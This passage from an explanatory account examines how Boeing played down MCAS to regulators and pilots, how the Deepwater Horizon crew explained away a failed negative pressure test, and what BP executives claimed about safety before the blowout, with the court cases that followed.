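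Boeing agreed in a December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines to cut the price of each MAX it delivered to the airline by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. By January 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

The target also affected the design. In 2013 an engineer asked for a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates the aircraft's speed so that pilots can check the measured figure. Managers refused, partly because of the cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. In July 2014 Boeing announced that existing 737 pilots would not need a simulator course, although the FAA was still questioning this. The FAA provisionally approved Level B two years later and estimated the course would take about two hours.

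None of this shows that anyone at Boeing thought the MAX was unsafe without simulator training, since a manager who sincerely believed that the two models flew almost identically would also have wanted to avoid that training. But the contract gave Boeing a strong reason not to draw attention to differences that might require more training, and its managers knew early on that MCAS might be one. On 4 May 2013 Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, sent senior colleagues a list of open risks, including the risk that an autopilot change required by MCAS could threaten the training target.

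### The 2013 plan for describing MCAS

According to an entry in Boeing's compliance database later that month, "every new buzzword" cost the company and airlines money through changed manuals and training. It suggested dropping the name MCAS. A group of employees discussed the idea and concluded, according to an email of 7 June, that emphasising that MCAS was a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". They therefore decided to keep using the name inside Boeing but describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing 737 function. They also agreed to make a presentation to the European regulator fit this description. An authorised representative approved the plan. No senior officials attended the meeting.

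The group was trying to influence how closely regulators looked at MCAS, and it wrote down its reason. But Boeing has a reasonable defence. It told the committee in September 2020 that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, by name and as a "new" system. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden MCAS from regulators, and that MCAS was technically part of speed trim. MCAS was also still the weak, high-speed version in 2013. The people at the meeting could sincerely have thought that extra scrutiny would waste money. They planned to play down a fact rather than hide it, and the minutes contain no sign that they knew of a danger.

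The description did more harm after March 2016, when Boeing made MCAS much stronger and let it work at low speeds. Boeing says it told the FAA about the low-speed change many times and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. However, the international panel that reviewed the certification found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans to describe the change, and that information about MCAS had reached separate FAA groups in fragments. As a result, the officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know the stronger version existed, although other FAA staff had watched it in flight.

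### How MCAS came out of the manuals

Teal and Leverkuhn approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016. At 11:16 that morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, emailed the FAA group responsible for pilot training to ask permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. Boeing argued that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". This fairly described the old version but not the one Boeing's managers had just approved. The FAA official who agreed to the request did not know about the redesign.

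The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign when he wrote, or whether anyone had coordinated the two events, though the timing looks suspicious. Prosecutors later alleged that he learned of the change in about November 2016. If they were right, his request in March was mistaken but honest. On 17 January 2017 he also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the tables that list differences between the two 737 models. This second request is harder to explain, because on the prosecutors' timeline he had known about the change for around two months.

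Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, told the committee in October 2019 that the company had wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft, not educate them on system details. The committee objected that the 2013 minutes recorded a different reason, to avoid extra certification and training. Boeing may have had both reasons. Its hazard rating assumed that pilots would treat a false MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser, whatever had caused it. Anyone who believed this could also believe that pilots did not need to know about MCAS, and not telling them also saved money.

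Boeing considered a cockpit light for MCAS in November 2012 but combined it with the existing warning light for speed trim. A separate light would have shown pilots that MCAS existed, but it would not have warned them of the fault behind the crashes. Boeing designed the light to come on when MCAS failed to activate, and in the crashes MCAS activated by mistake.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing did not mention MCAS in its 6 November 2018 bulletin to crews. The FAA also left MCAS out of its emergency directive, deleting a reference to it from a draft. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they had asked about it.

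On 30 January 2019 a Boeing official wrote to the FAA that the company's reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manuals were still valid and that MCAS did not affect flight safety. The official asked for only Level A training. Boeing was revising the software by then, so the official may have had the safer version in mind. But aircraft in service still had the old software, and according to the SEC, a Boeing safety review had found by the end of the previous November that MCAS was an ongoing safety issue. If the official knew of that review, the letter is hard to defend as an honest account of the risk. The FAA replied on 1 March, nine days before the second crash, that Level A might not be enough.

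### The alert that did not work

Boeing's handling of the angle-of-attack disagreement alert is the clearest case of withholding. The alert tells pilots when the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors give different readings. It was supposed to be standard on every MAX, but the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional display that most airlines had not bought. More than 80 percent of the fleet therefore lacked a working alert.

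The fault itself seems to have been an honest mistake. Boeing blamed its software supplier, but the committee found that Boeing had tested and approved the software in July 2015 without noticing the problem. What Boeing did after discovering the fault is harder to excuse:

- In August 2017 it reported the problem to the supplier. An authorised representative agreed to postpone a fix until 2020, when Boeing planned to introduce a larger version of the MAX.
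- It prepared a notice to tell airlines but never sent it. The supplier wrongly believed that Boeing had told them.
- In August 2018 it gave Lion Air a manual that described how the alert was meant to work and did not mention the fault.
- By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert. It told the FAA and its customers only afterwards.

The employees who postponed the fix could have sincerely thought the problem was minor. Boeing did not class the alert as critical to safety, and the FAA later confirmed that its safety rules did not require one. But the FAA said that once the alert was part of the approved design, Boeing had to make it work on every aircraft it produced.

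The unsent notice shows that somebody at Boeing recognised that airlines would want to know the alert did not work. The committee went further and said that Boeing "knowingly deceived" Lion Air's pilots. That is fair to say of the company, which knew about the fault when it supplied the manual. It is less certain that any one person knowingly deceived them, because the people who issued the manual may not have known about the fault.

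It is also unclear how much a working alert would have helped. The alert should have reported the sensor disagreement on the Lion Air flight, but the crew already had several other warnings to deal with, and they would not have learned about MCAS from it.

### The trial of Mark Forkner

Forkner was the obvious person for prosecutors to pursue. He led the team that told the FAA's training group how the MAX differed from the older 737, and he had openly fought simulator training. In March 2017 he wrote to colleagues that Boeing would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require it. That summer he talked one airline out of simulator training. In December he boasted to a colleague that his efforts to dissuade airlines had saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

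The most damaging document was a 2016 message in which Forkner told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The word "unknowingly" indicates that he was describing a false statement he had believed when he made it. The message therefore supports his honesty up to that point, but it also suggests that by then he knew he had told the FAA something wrong.

A federal grand jury indicted him in 2021. The Justice Department's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* sets out the allegation that he discovered an important change to MCAS and intentionally withheld it from the FAA's training group. As a result, the group allegedly deleted all mention of MCAS from the final version of its July 2017 report on the MAX, on which US airlines had to base their pilot training. The indictment also accused him of scheming to obtain tens of millions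 of dollars for Boeing from airlines that did not have this information. It contained two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts and four of wire fraud.

CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA* reports that testimony in his Fort Worth trial on the four counts of wire fraud took less than three days. The defence argued that Boeing's engineers had not told Forkner about the changes to MCAS, and that Boeing and FAA officials had made him a scapegoat to avoid blame for the crashes. Its only witness was a current Boeing pilot, and Forkner did not testify. The jury deliberated for less than two hours before acquitting him on 23 March 2022.

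The defence's account fits the rest of the evidence quite well. As far as the committee's account shows, Forkner took no part in the engineers' discussions that June about repeated activation, and even Teal said he had approved MCAS without understanding how it worked. Forkner may have learned in November that MCAS had changed without learning how powerful it had become. This would not fully explain why he asked the FAA two months later to delete more references to MCAS, but it makes an innocent explanation easier to believe.

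### The criminal case against Boeing

Prosecutors had charged Boeing more than a year before Forkner's trial. According to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), they alleged that two Boeing employees had intentionally misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. On the same day, Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts in the charge and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend a case while the defendant meets certain conditions. The case then went through several reversals, most of which the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records:

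| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, and Boeing signed the deferred prosecution agreement. |
| January 2023 | Boeing pleaded not guilty at a court hearing. |
| May 2024 | The Justice Department said Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. |
| December 2024 | The court rejected a deal in which Boeing would have pleaded guilty. |
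| May 2025 | Boeing and the department signed a non-prosecution agreement. |
| November 2025 | The court dismissed the charge at the department's request. |
| March 2026 | The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a challenge by victims' families. |

When the Justice Department listed Boeing's breaches in 2024, it did not include the company's 2023 plea, though that plea may seem to contradict Boeing's 2021 admission. Later events suggest that the court still regarded the admission as important.

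Under the 2025 agreement, Boeing had to pay a $243.6 million fine, give $444.5 million to victims' beneficiaries, and spend $455 million on improving its compliance, FlightGlobal reported. Prosecutors argued that the agreement was quicker than a trial and avoided the risk of losing. They also said that the families of 110 victims either supported settling the case before trial or did not oppose the agreement, according to Fortune (2025). Other families fought the agreement.

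Judge Reed O'Connor, who had also presided over Forkner's trial, dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025 but wrote that the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed to protect the flying public. He rejected the idea that prosecutors might lose at trial, saying that they had "a confession from Boeing". But he concluded that he had no authority to refuse the dismissal just because he disagreed with the government about the public interest.

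On 31 March 2026, the appeal judges ruled that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights in negotiating the 2025 agreement, and that the challenge to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because that agreement had ended. They did not rule on Boeing's conduct, and they said they had no power to review whether the dismissal was right.

The families then asked the full appeals court to review the decision (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, April 2026), but the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Prosecutors can still refile the charge if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement.

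Boeing made a broader admission in a civil case in August 2026, when it accepted 100 percent responsibility for the Ethiopian Airlines crash in open court (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash feels*). A federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer who died in the crash (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*). A company can accept responsibility for a crash without conceding that any of its employees lied.

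### How Boeing could admit a deception after which nobody was convicted

The two cases involved different crimes. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, which can include deceiving a federal agency to obstruct its work. Forkner was tried for wire fraud, which requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, in his case the airlines' money. A juror could have believed that he misled the FAA and still acquitted him if the prosecution had not proved that he set out to cheat the airlines. The jury did not give its reasons, so nobody can say whether this decided the case.

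The evidence against Boeing also differed from the evidence against Forkner. A company is generally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, so Boeing could admit to the acts of two employees without their consent. Forkner had not signed the agreement and was free to dispute all of it. Prosecutors could use Boeing's admission against Boeing, but they had to prove their case against Forkner without it, beyond reasonable doubt. O'Connor could therefore reasonably think that Boeing was likely to be convicted, even after a jury in his own courtroom had quickly acquitted Forkner.

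Boeing's admission was also part of a deal in which the company paid about $2.5 billion and avoided a trial, so no defence lawyer cross-examined anyone about whether the account was true. Boeing had some interest in blaming the deception on two employees rather than on its leadership, which is close to what Forkner's lawyers meant when they called him a scapegoat. But the admission was expensive and left Boeing open to further prosecution, so it was more than a formality.

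The evidence is strong that the FAA's training group made its decision without the information it needed. Until November 2016, this could have happened without anyone lying. The engineers knew that MCAS had become stronger, and Forkner knew what he had told the FAA, but perhaps nobody had connected the two facts. His message suggests that he then did, at least in part. The dispute is about why the training group did not hear of the change during the eight months before it published its report. Boeing has admitted that the reason was deliberate deception, but prosecutors could not prove this against the one person they tried.

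The charge against Boeing concerned two employees, so it left open how much the company's top executives knew. Subsidiaries of Norwegian Air are suing Boeing, alleging that it overstated the MAX's safety when it sold them the aircraft. According to Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*, they have asked a federal judge to order a former executive to testify about what Boeing's leaders learned during the MAX's development.

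## How the Deepwater Horizon crew explained away a failed test

Unlike the FAA officials who set the training for 737 MAX pilots, the men on the Deepwater Horizon who declared BP's Macondo well secure on the evening of 20 April 2010 had seen the decisive reading. They discussed it for more than an hour, settled on an explanation and continued work, and the rig exploded less than two hours later.

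### What the test should show

BP had finished drilling Macondo and planned to leave it sealed until another rig could prepare it for production. Heavy drilling mud still filled the well and the riser (the pipe that connected the well to the rig), and its weight held back the oil and gas. The crew was about to replace the mud in the riser and in the top 3,367 feet of the well with seawater, which is much lighter. After that, only the cement at the bottom would keep the oil and gas out, unless the crew noticed a leak and closed the blowout preventer.

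A negative pressure test recreates those conditions while the crew can still reverse them. The crew pumps seawater down the drill pipe and closes a rubber seal in the blowout preventer, so the mud in the riser no longer presses on the well. They then let fluid out until the pressure drops to zero, and wait. If the well is sound, the pressure stays at zero when the pipe is closed, and nothing flows out when it is open. Macondo had already passed two other kinds of pressure test that day, but neither could check the cement at the bottom.

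The experts at the later civil trial all agreed on what counts as a pass, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014). Calvin Barnhill, who testified for Transocean, added that "the tie goes to the failed test," meaning that an inconclusive test is a failed one.

### The readings

BP's two well site leaders, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, supervised the test, with Vidrine taking over from Kaluza partway through. Transocean's crew carried it out. The senior crew members in the drill shack that evening were Dewey Revette, the driller, and Jason Anderson, the toolpusher, who supervised the drill crew.

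The crew pumped a buffer fluid between the seawater and the mud to keep them apart. BP used 454 barrels of leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock, more than twice the usual amount of buffer. Using the material in the well let BP dump it at sea afterwards instead of shipping it ashore as hazardous waste. The drilling-fluid contractor had warned that the mixture might set in narrow passages. Lawyers for the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found no evidence that anyone had ever used or tested it as a buffer.

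The crew could measure pressure in the drill pipe or in the kill line, a narrow pipe that ran from the rig to the blowout preventer. These were the main readings, in pounds per square inch (psi):

| Time | What the crew did | Drill pipe pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 4:53 p.m. | Closed the seal | 2,325, about 700 too high |
| 4:58 p.m. | Let fluid out | Fell only to 260, then rose to 1,262 |
| 5:26 p.m. | Let fluid out again | Fell to 0, then rose to 773 |
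| 5:53 p.m. | Let fluid out through the kill line | Fell to about 0, then rose to 1,400 |
| From about 7:15 p.m. | Watched the open kill line for 30 minutes | Stayed at 1,400, with 0 and no flow on the kill line |

The first failure had a possible harmless explanation. At about 5:10 p.m. the crew shone a flashlight into the riser and saw the fluid level dropping, because fluid was leaking past the rubber seal into the well below. They tightened the seal and topped up the riser, and the level held. But the pressure came back twice more. The release at 5:26 also produced about 15 barrels of fluid. A sound well would have produced three to five, but nobody on the rig had calculated how much to expect.

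An expert later called the rise to 1,400 psi a "conclusive failure". The pressure was roughly what the oil and gas would have produced with no cement at the bottom of the well.

Vidrine then insisted on repeating the test on the kill line. BP's permit specified that line, but the commission's lawyers thought he was also worried about the drill pipe. Less than a barrel of water came out, and then nothing for half an hour. On its own, this result would have been a pass. But the drill pipe and the kill line led into the same space, so they should have shown the same pressure. Something had blocked the kill line. Judge Carl Barbier, who presided over the civil trial, thought the blockage was probably BP's buffer fluid. The commission's lawyers also considered a closed valve, leftover mud and solidified gas. At about 7:55 p.m. the site leaders declared the test a success, and the Transocean crew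 agreed.

### The "bladder effect"

The group explained the 1,400 psi with a theory that became known as the "bladder effect". Heavy mud in the riser was supposedly pushing down on the rubber seal, which passed the pressure to the fluid below. Lee Lambert, a trainee site leader, testified that Anderson had proposed this, and BP's notes of its interviews with Kaluza and Vidrine match his account. Anderson reportedly told the two site leaders that "this happens all the time", and Revette said he had seen it too.

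Every industry expert the commission's lawyers consulted said no such effect exists. Even if it did, the pressure should have disappeared once the crew let fluid out. The theory also didn't explain the kill line, because pressure on the fluid below the seal should have reached both pipes.

Anderson may not have come up with the idea. He and Revette died in the explosion, all three accounts came from BP employees, and Transocean disputed them. The commission's lawyers noted that the accounts matched and that no other evidence contradicted them. Barbier thought the theory had more likely come from Kaluza. Five days after the blowout, Kaluza emailed BP a more detailed version without crediting Anderson. Lambert also testified that he had asked Kaluza whether the effect was possible, and Kaluza had said it was. This is fairly weak evidence of who thought of it first, because Kaluza could have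 heard the idea from Anderson and developed it over those five days.

The site leaders seem to have accepted the theory largely because they trusted the crew's experience. Kaluza told BP's investigators that if Anderson had seen the effect so many times, it must be real. Transocean said that its crew had relied on BP to make the final assessment. Each side could therefore be reassured by the other's agreement, much as Marshall's managers had been by Thiokol's before the Challenger launch. Lambert conceded after the blowout that the explanation made no sense.

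The commission's lawyers concluded that the men had assumed from the start that the cement was sound and "kept running tests and proposing explanations until they convinced themselves". The sequence of events supports this. Taking a second measurement on the kill line was sensible, but the men let the reassuring reading override the alarming one when they needed to explain both. They could also have reopened the seal, pumped the misplaced buffer fluid out of the well and restarted the test, but they never did, even though they knew that some of the fluid had leaked below the seal.

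The psychologists Roberts, Flin and Cleland (2015) reached a similar view in *Everything was fine*, where they argued that passing the positive pressure test that morning had led the crew to expect another pass. They worked mainly from the official investigations and favored the lawyers' report wherever sources conflicted, so their study does not independently confirm the lawyers' conclusion.

### A test without a definition of failure

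Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test, and the regulator did not require one. In its final written instructions, the drilling-fluid contractor told the crew only to conduct the test. A BP engineer had left it out of a draft plan on 12 April. Kaluza also left it out of his briefing to the crew until Transocean's manager on the rig told him to add it. He later admitted, "We didn't talk about what if the negative test fails." Mark Hafle, BP's senior drilling engineer in Houston, phoned Kaluza that afternoon and got the impression that Kaluza was not really clear about the procedure, but they ended the call without resolving the matter.

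Transocean argued that its crew were tradesmen who could not be expected to interpret such complicated results. The commission's lawyers found this inconsistent, because Transocean trained its crews to spot "kicks" (inflows of oil or gas) while drilling, and the test amounts to lowering the pressure and watching for one. On 8 March, Revette and several of the same colleagues had recognised a kick at Macondo and shut the well, although it took them about half an hour.

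The crew probably knew what an inflow, or kick, looked like but did not expect one while abandoning the well. In a study of 48 deepwater kicks in the Gulf of Mexico, only one had occurred at that stage. A written limit, such as a pressure above which the test has failed, would have told them little they did not know, but it would have made the reading much harder to explain away.

### The North Sea near miss

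Four months earlier, another Transocean crew had come close to a blowout. On 23 December 2009, according to Offshore Engineer's *Sedco 711*, a crew at Shell's Bardolino field in the North Sea was circulating seawater through a well that had just passed an equivalent test. A valve deep in the well then failed, and oil and gas reached the drill floor before the crew regained control. The commission's lawyers reported that investigators thought the successful test had left the crew "blinkered" and led them to attribute signs of a kick to other work on the rig.

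Transocean held two conference calls and sent a full advisory, but only for its North Sea staff. It posted a shorter notice on a document system open to the whole fleet but did not alert crews to it. The commission's lawyers found no evidence that anyone on the Deepwater Horizon knew about the incident.

Fox News' *Safety Warning Preceded Gulf Rig Blast* (2015) gives a different account, based on documents that the Wall Street Journal had reviewed. It reports that on 5 April Transocean warned the Deepwater Horizon's crew in a ten-page advisory that included the words "Do not be complacent". It also describes calls with managers across a fleet of nearly 150 rigs. The two accounts conflict over who was on the calls, but less over the advisory, since Transocean could have issued it without anyone on the rig reading it.

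The warning would probably not have changed how the crew interpreted the 1,400 psi. The North Sea well really had passed its test, so the lesson was to keep watching the well afterwards. That could have helped in the last hour at Macondo, where drill pipe pressure showed its first discernible rise at least 40 minutes before the crew acted to control the well (Lloyd's Market Association, 2025).

### Whether the men believed the well was safe

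The men's behaviour after the test is good evidence that they did not know the well was leaking. They stayed on the rig and began pumping out the mud that was holding back the oil and gas. Randy Ezell, Transocean's senior toolpusher, spoke to Anderson about the test by phone at 9:20 p.m. The phrase "everything was fine" comes from Ezell's testimony about that call. At 9:30 the crew noticed a strange pressure difference, stopped the pumps and discussed it calmly. Anderson told a colleague that it would take a little longer to work out, then left for the pump room. He was back in the drill shack, trying to control the well with Revette and the assistant driller Stephen Curtis, when the rig exploded, and all three died.

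This shows that they did not expect a disaster, but it doesn't rule out doubts about the test. Someone could suspect that something was wrong and still trust the blowout preventer to protect them.

Kaluza was probably sincere. A week after the explosion, he still called the test results "rock solid". He had an interest in defending his judgment, but someone inventing an excuse would be unlikely to choose the bladder effect, which experts could dismiss at once. Patrick O'Bryan, BP's vice president for drilling in the Gulf, answered Kaluza's email about it with more than 500 question marks.

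Vidrine's beliefs are harder to establish. He told BP's investigators that the results had looked "squirrely" and he had gone on about the drill pipe for so long that the crew found it funny. Barbier gave little weight to the suggestion that the crew had not taken the problem seriously, because other witnesses, including Lambert, said the crew had. Vidrine also had reason to present himself afterwards as the cautious one. But his insistence on a second test fits with real concern, and half an hour without a drip from the kill line may have reassured him.

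### The call to Houston

Vidrine then spoke to Hafle by phone from 8:52 to 9:02 p.m. The commission's lawyers wrote in 2011 that Vidrine mentioned problems with the test, perhaps including the 1,400 psi, and told Hafle they had been resolved. The lawyers saw no evidence of further discussion with BP's staff on shore.

In 2014, Barbier found that Hafle had questioned the result. Barbier relied on BP's notes of a July 2010 interview with Hafle. According to the notes, Hafle told Vidrine that a properly set-up test could not show pressure on the drill pipe and none on the kill line, and suggested checking for trapped pressure or a wrongly set valve. Vidrine replied that he was fully satisfied with the test, and Hafle assumed there was no problem.

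Neither man testified at the trial, so the notes are second-hand, and Hafle may have wanted to show that he had raised an objection. But he gave this account in front of his own lawyers and BP's, and it reflects poorly on him because it means he saw the contradiction and let it go. So the notes are fairly good evidence that Vidrine heard a specific reason to doubt the test while there was still time to act. Pumping stopped at 9:08 for a pollution check, and Vidrine ordered the crew to resume at 9:14. One BP expert estimated that the oil and gas did not get past the blowout preventer until about 9:38.

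BP's accident report did not mention the call. It stated that investigators had found no evidence that the crew or site leaders had consulted anyone outside their team about the abnormal pressure, although the investigators had the notes. Mark Bly, who led the investigation, testified that they left the call out because it came after the men had accepted the test. Barbier called this explanation "untenable" and inferred that the investigators wanted to protect BP from further blame. If he was right, the omission is a clearer case of concealment than anything the men did during the test.

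### Gross negligence and BP's objections

The call became central to the finding of gross negligence. That finding greatly raised the fines BP could face under the Clean Water Act, to as much as $18 billion according to Insurance Journal (2014). Barbier defined gross negligence as an extreme departure from the care that the circumstances required. Because the law was unsettled, he also applied the stricter standard of recklessness. A person can be reckless without realising how great a danger is, if they know facts that would make its scale clear to a reasonable person.

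Barbier could therefore find Vidrine reckless without finding that he privately thought the test had failed. It was enough that Vidrine knew about the conflicting pressures, which Hafle had just told him were impossible in a proper test, and that repeating the test would have cost little compared with the danger. Barbier found Hafle reckless too, because he could have asked more questions or checked the data on his computer. As a separate ground, Barbier held that a series of careless decisions by BP amounted to gross negligence. He assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton.

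In a statement carried by Oilfield Technology's *BP*, the company said that gross negligence was "a very high bar" and that the evidence had not met it. It had made two more specific arguments at trial:

- Hafle had not been sure whether Vidrine was describing the first test or the second. This makes his silence easier to understand, but Barbier answered that he only had to ask. It also does nothing for Vidrine, who knew which test he meant.
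- A company should not pay higher penalties for misconduct by employees unless it authorised or approved what they did. Barbier rejected this because Congress had removed a similar requirement from the Act in 1990.

BP also asked Barbier to change some of his findings, including the one about the series of careless decisions. He refused in November 2014, noting that the request did not challenge the finding based on the pressure test (US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, *Order*, 2014). BP then appealed the gross negligence ruling to the Fifth Circuit (Law360, *BP Fights Deepwater 'Gross Negligence' Finding In 5th Circ*).

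### The prosecutions of the site leaders

BP and Transocean subsidiaries had already pleaded guilty to crimes arising from the disaster, and each admitted negligence over the test. Prosecutors had much less success against the two site leaders. Insurance Journal's *Jury Clears BP Manager of Clean Water Act Charge* (2016) reports that a grand jury indicted Kaluza and Vidrine in 2012 on 22 manslaughter counts each, two for every man who died. The court threw out half of these, and prosecutors dropped the rest in December 2015, leaving one misdemeanour pollution charge against each man.

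Vidrine pleaded guilty to negligently discharging oil. In April 2016 a judge sentenced him to ten months' probation, the Associated Press (2016) reported. His plea deal also called for 100 hours of community service and $50,000 in restitution. Kaluza went to trial. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal jury finds engineer not guilty in BP oil spill case*, his lawyer argued that he had finished his shift and was not the one who misread the test, and other rig workers supported this. The jury acquitted him in less than two hours.

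The acquittal is hard to reconcile with Barbier's view that Kaluza had probably come up with the bladder effect. But the jury needed proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and Vidrine, not Kaluza, gave the order to go ahead. Neither case settled what the men believed, because a person can be negligent while sincerely thinking a well is safe.

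## What BP's executives said about safety before the blowout

For three years before the blowout, BP's senior executives claimed that the company had learned how to prevent explosions and leaks wherever it worked, a much broader judgment than the one Kaluza and Vidrine had to make about a single well. Investors who lost money after the blowout sued over that claim, and Judge Keith Ellison in Texas had to consider whether the executives had reason to know it was false.

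### The public claims

After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, BP commissioned an inquiry led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The Baker Panel reported in January 2007 that BP's managers had failed to distinguish occupational safety, which protects individual workers from injuries such as falls, from process safety, which prevents fires, explosions and blowouts. BP publicly promised to follow the panel's ten recommendations.

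Tony Hayward, who became chief executive that May, often reported on how the work was going. Ellison (2012), in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation*, sorted the statements investors challenged into 46 groups and attributed 19 of them to Hayward, more than to anyone else. On 8 November 2007 Hayward told an audience in Houston that BP was continuing to implement the panel's "roadmap". On 27 February 2008 he told investors that it was "making good progress" on the recommendations. On 15 April 2010, five days before the explosion, he told shareholders that safety was BP's top priority and that "we can see clear progress".

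BP's main reform was a new operating management system, a common set of safety requirements and procedures. In the annual review of 24 February 2009, Hayward wrote that it governed "how every BP project, site, operation and facility is managed". In the annual report he signed the following month, BP listed the Gulf of Mexico among the sites that had completed the move to the system in 2008.

BP also had to tell the federal regulator how it would deal with a spill. In its exploration plan for Macondo, which was public by 10 March 2009, it certified that it could respond "to the maximum extent practicable" to a worst-case spill of 162,000 barrels a day. In its response plan for the whole Gulf, filed on 30 June 2009, BP claimed that it and its contractors could recover about 491,721 barrels a day.

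### What people inside BP knew

The investors alleged that an internal strategy document had warned BP's executives in December 2008 of major process safety concerns in the Gulf. In September 2009 BP auditors found overdue maintenance on the Deepwater Horizon, including on the blowout preventer, that could "lead to loss of life, serious injury or environmental damage". In December 2009 Kevin Lacy, BP's senior vice president for drilling in the Gulf, allegedly told Andy Inglis, the head of exploration and production, that BP lacked commitment to process safety there.

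A company can make progress and still have serious problems, so these warnings do not prove that Hayward's reports were false. It is also unclear how many of the warnings he saw. After a pipeline leak in Alaska in 2006, the consultants Booz Allen Hamilton told BP that critical information about risk was not reaching its senior leaders. In a March 2010 survey, 46 percent of BP crew members, including some on the Deepwater Horizon, said they feared retaliation for reporting unsafe situations. Hayward may therefore not have heard about some of the problems. But the consultants' report also gave BP's leaders good reason to doubt that a lack of bad news meant operations were safe.

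Ellison (2013), in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation*, recounts that Hayward chaired the committee that approved the design of BP's operating management system. John Mogford, who helped design the system, testified that the committee had discussed applying it only to sites that BP owned and operated. In early 2010, contractors owned the rigs, including the Deepwater Horizon, at six of the seven wells BP was working on in the Gulf.

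BP replied that it compared contractors' safety rules with its own and required them to close any gaps, so the system did in a sense cover every site. Hayward's language also matched what his staff had told him, since Mogford himself had written in a March 2007 report to the committee that the system "will apply to all operations". Hayward could have known about the exception for contractors and still thought his description fair. The investors' lawyers later argued that BP had held contractors to only some of its personal injury rules and none of its process safety rules. If so, the exception mattered a great deal, but Ellison declined to consider the argument because it was not in their written complaint.

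The statement that the Gulf had completed the change in 2008 is harder to defend. According to the investors, Inglis told Hayward in February 2009, a month before the annual report came out, that the Gulf had not completed it. BP's lawyers conceded in court that the statement was untrue. They argued that BP used "site" to mean a whole regional unit, that the Gulf unit had adopted the system at its top level, and that Hayward had probably not noticed how outsiders would read the word. Ellison thought this plausible but no more convincing than the investors' explanation.

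BP's spill response plan was the least accurate of its claims. BP had said it could recover about eight times the roughly 60,000 barrels a day that the well leaked, but about seven weeks into the spill it was collecting only 15,000. The plan discussed protecting walruses, sea lions and sea otters, none of which live in the Gulf, and named a professor who had died several years earlier as its wildlife expert. The presidential commission on the spill found that parts of the plan came from nearly identical plans for other oil companies. Errors this obvious suggest that nobody at BP had read the plan closely enough to believe or disbelieve it.

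### How good injury figures could mislead

In his February 2008 presentation, Hayward supported his claims with BP's rate of recordable injuries, which he called "the standard measure of safety in our industry" and which had improved threefold in eight years. The rate was a poor guide to the risk of a blowout. Injuries are common enough for a company to track from year to year, and guardrails, harnesses and training can reduce them. Blowouts are rare, and those measures do nothing to prevent causes such as bad cement or a crew misreading the tests that show whether a well is leaking.

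The Deepwater Horizon had gone seven years without an injury that kept a worker off the job. On the day of the explosion, two managers from BP and two from Transocean flew out to the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on this record. One was Patrick O'Bryan, BP's vice president for drilling in the Gulf. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, examined the visit in *Disastrous Decisions* (2012). The visitors took an interest in matters such as whether safety harness inspections were up to date. They also passed through the drill shack while the crew was puzzling over the failed pressure test, but soon moved on to stay out of the way. Hopkins argued that they had the experience to ask useful questions about the well but were focused on injuries.

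The visitors, like the crew, were still on board when the rig exploded, so they too presumably thought it was safe. The injury record remained persuasive even after the explosion. On 6 May 2010 Robert Dudley, a BP director, told an audience in Boston that the rig's safety record "had been excellent" and had recently won awards.

BP's leaders had less excuse than most for judging process safety by injury rates, because the Baker Panel had warned them against it 13 months before Hayward's presentation. But Hayward also told investors that equipment failures and oil spills of more than one barrel had become less common, and these are more closely related to process safety than injuries are. Most of the panel's recommendations were about BP's US refineries, so BP could have made progress on them without drilling wells any more safely. Hayward may have sincerely believed in the reforms because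 he was thinking of the places where they had gone furthest.

### What the fraud case tested

A false statement to investors is fraud under US securities law only if the speaker had scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or severe recklessness. Severe recklessness is an extreme departure from ordinary care, where the danger of misleading people is so obvious that the speaker must have been aware of it.

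BP asked Ellison to dismiss the case before trial. When deciding such a request, a judge assumes that the investors' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to fraud. For scienter, the judge also considers innocent explanations, and the claim survives if a guilty explanation is at least as convincing. Ellison therefore ruled on the investors' allegations without finding that anyone at BP had lied.

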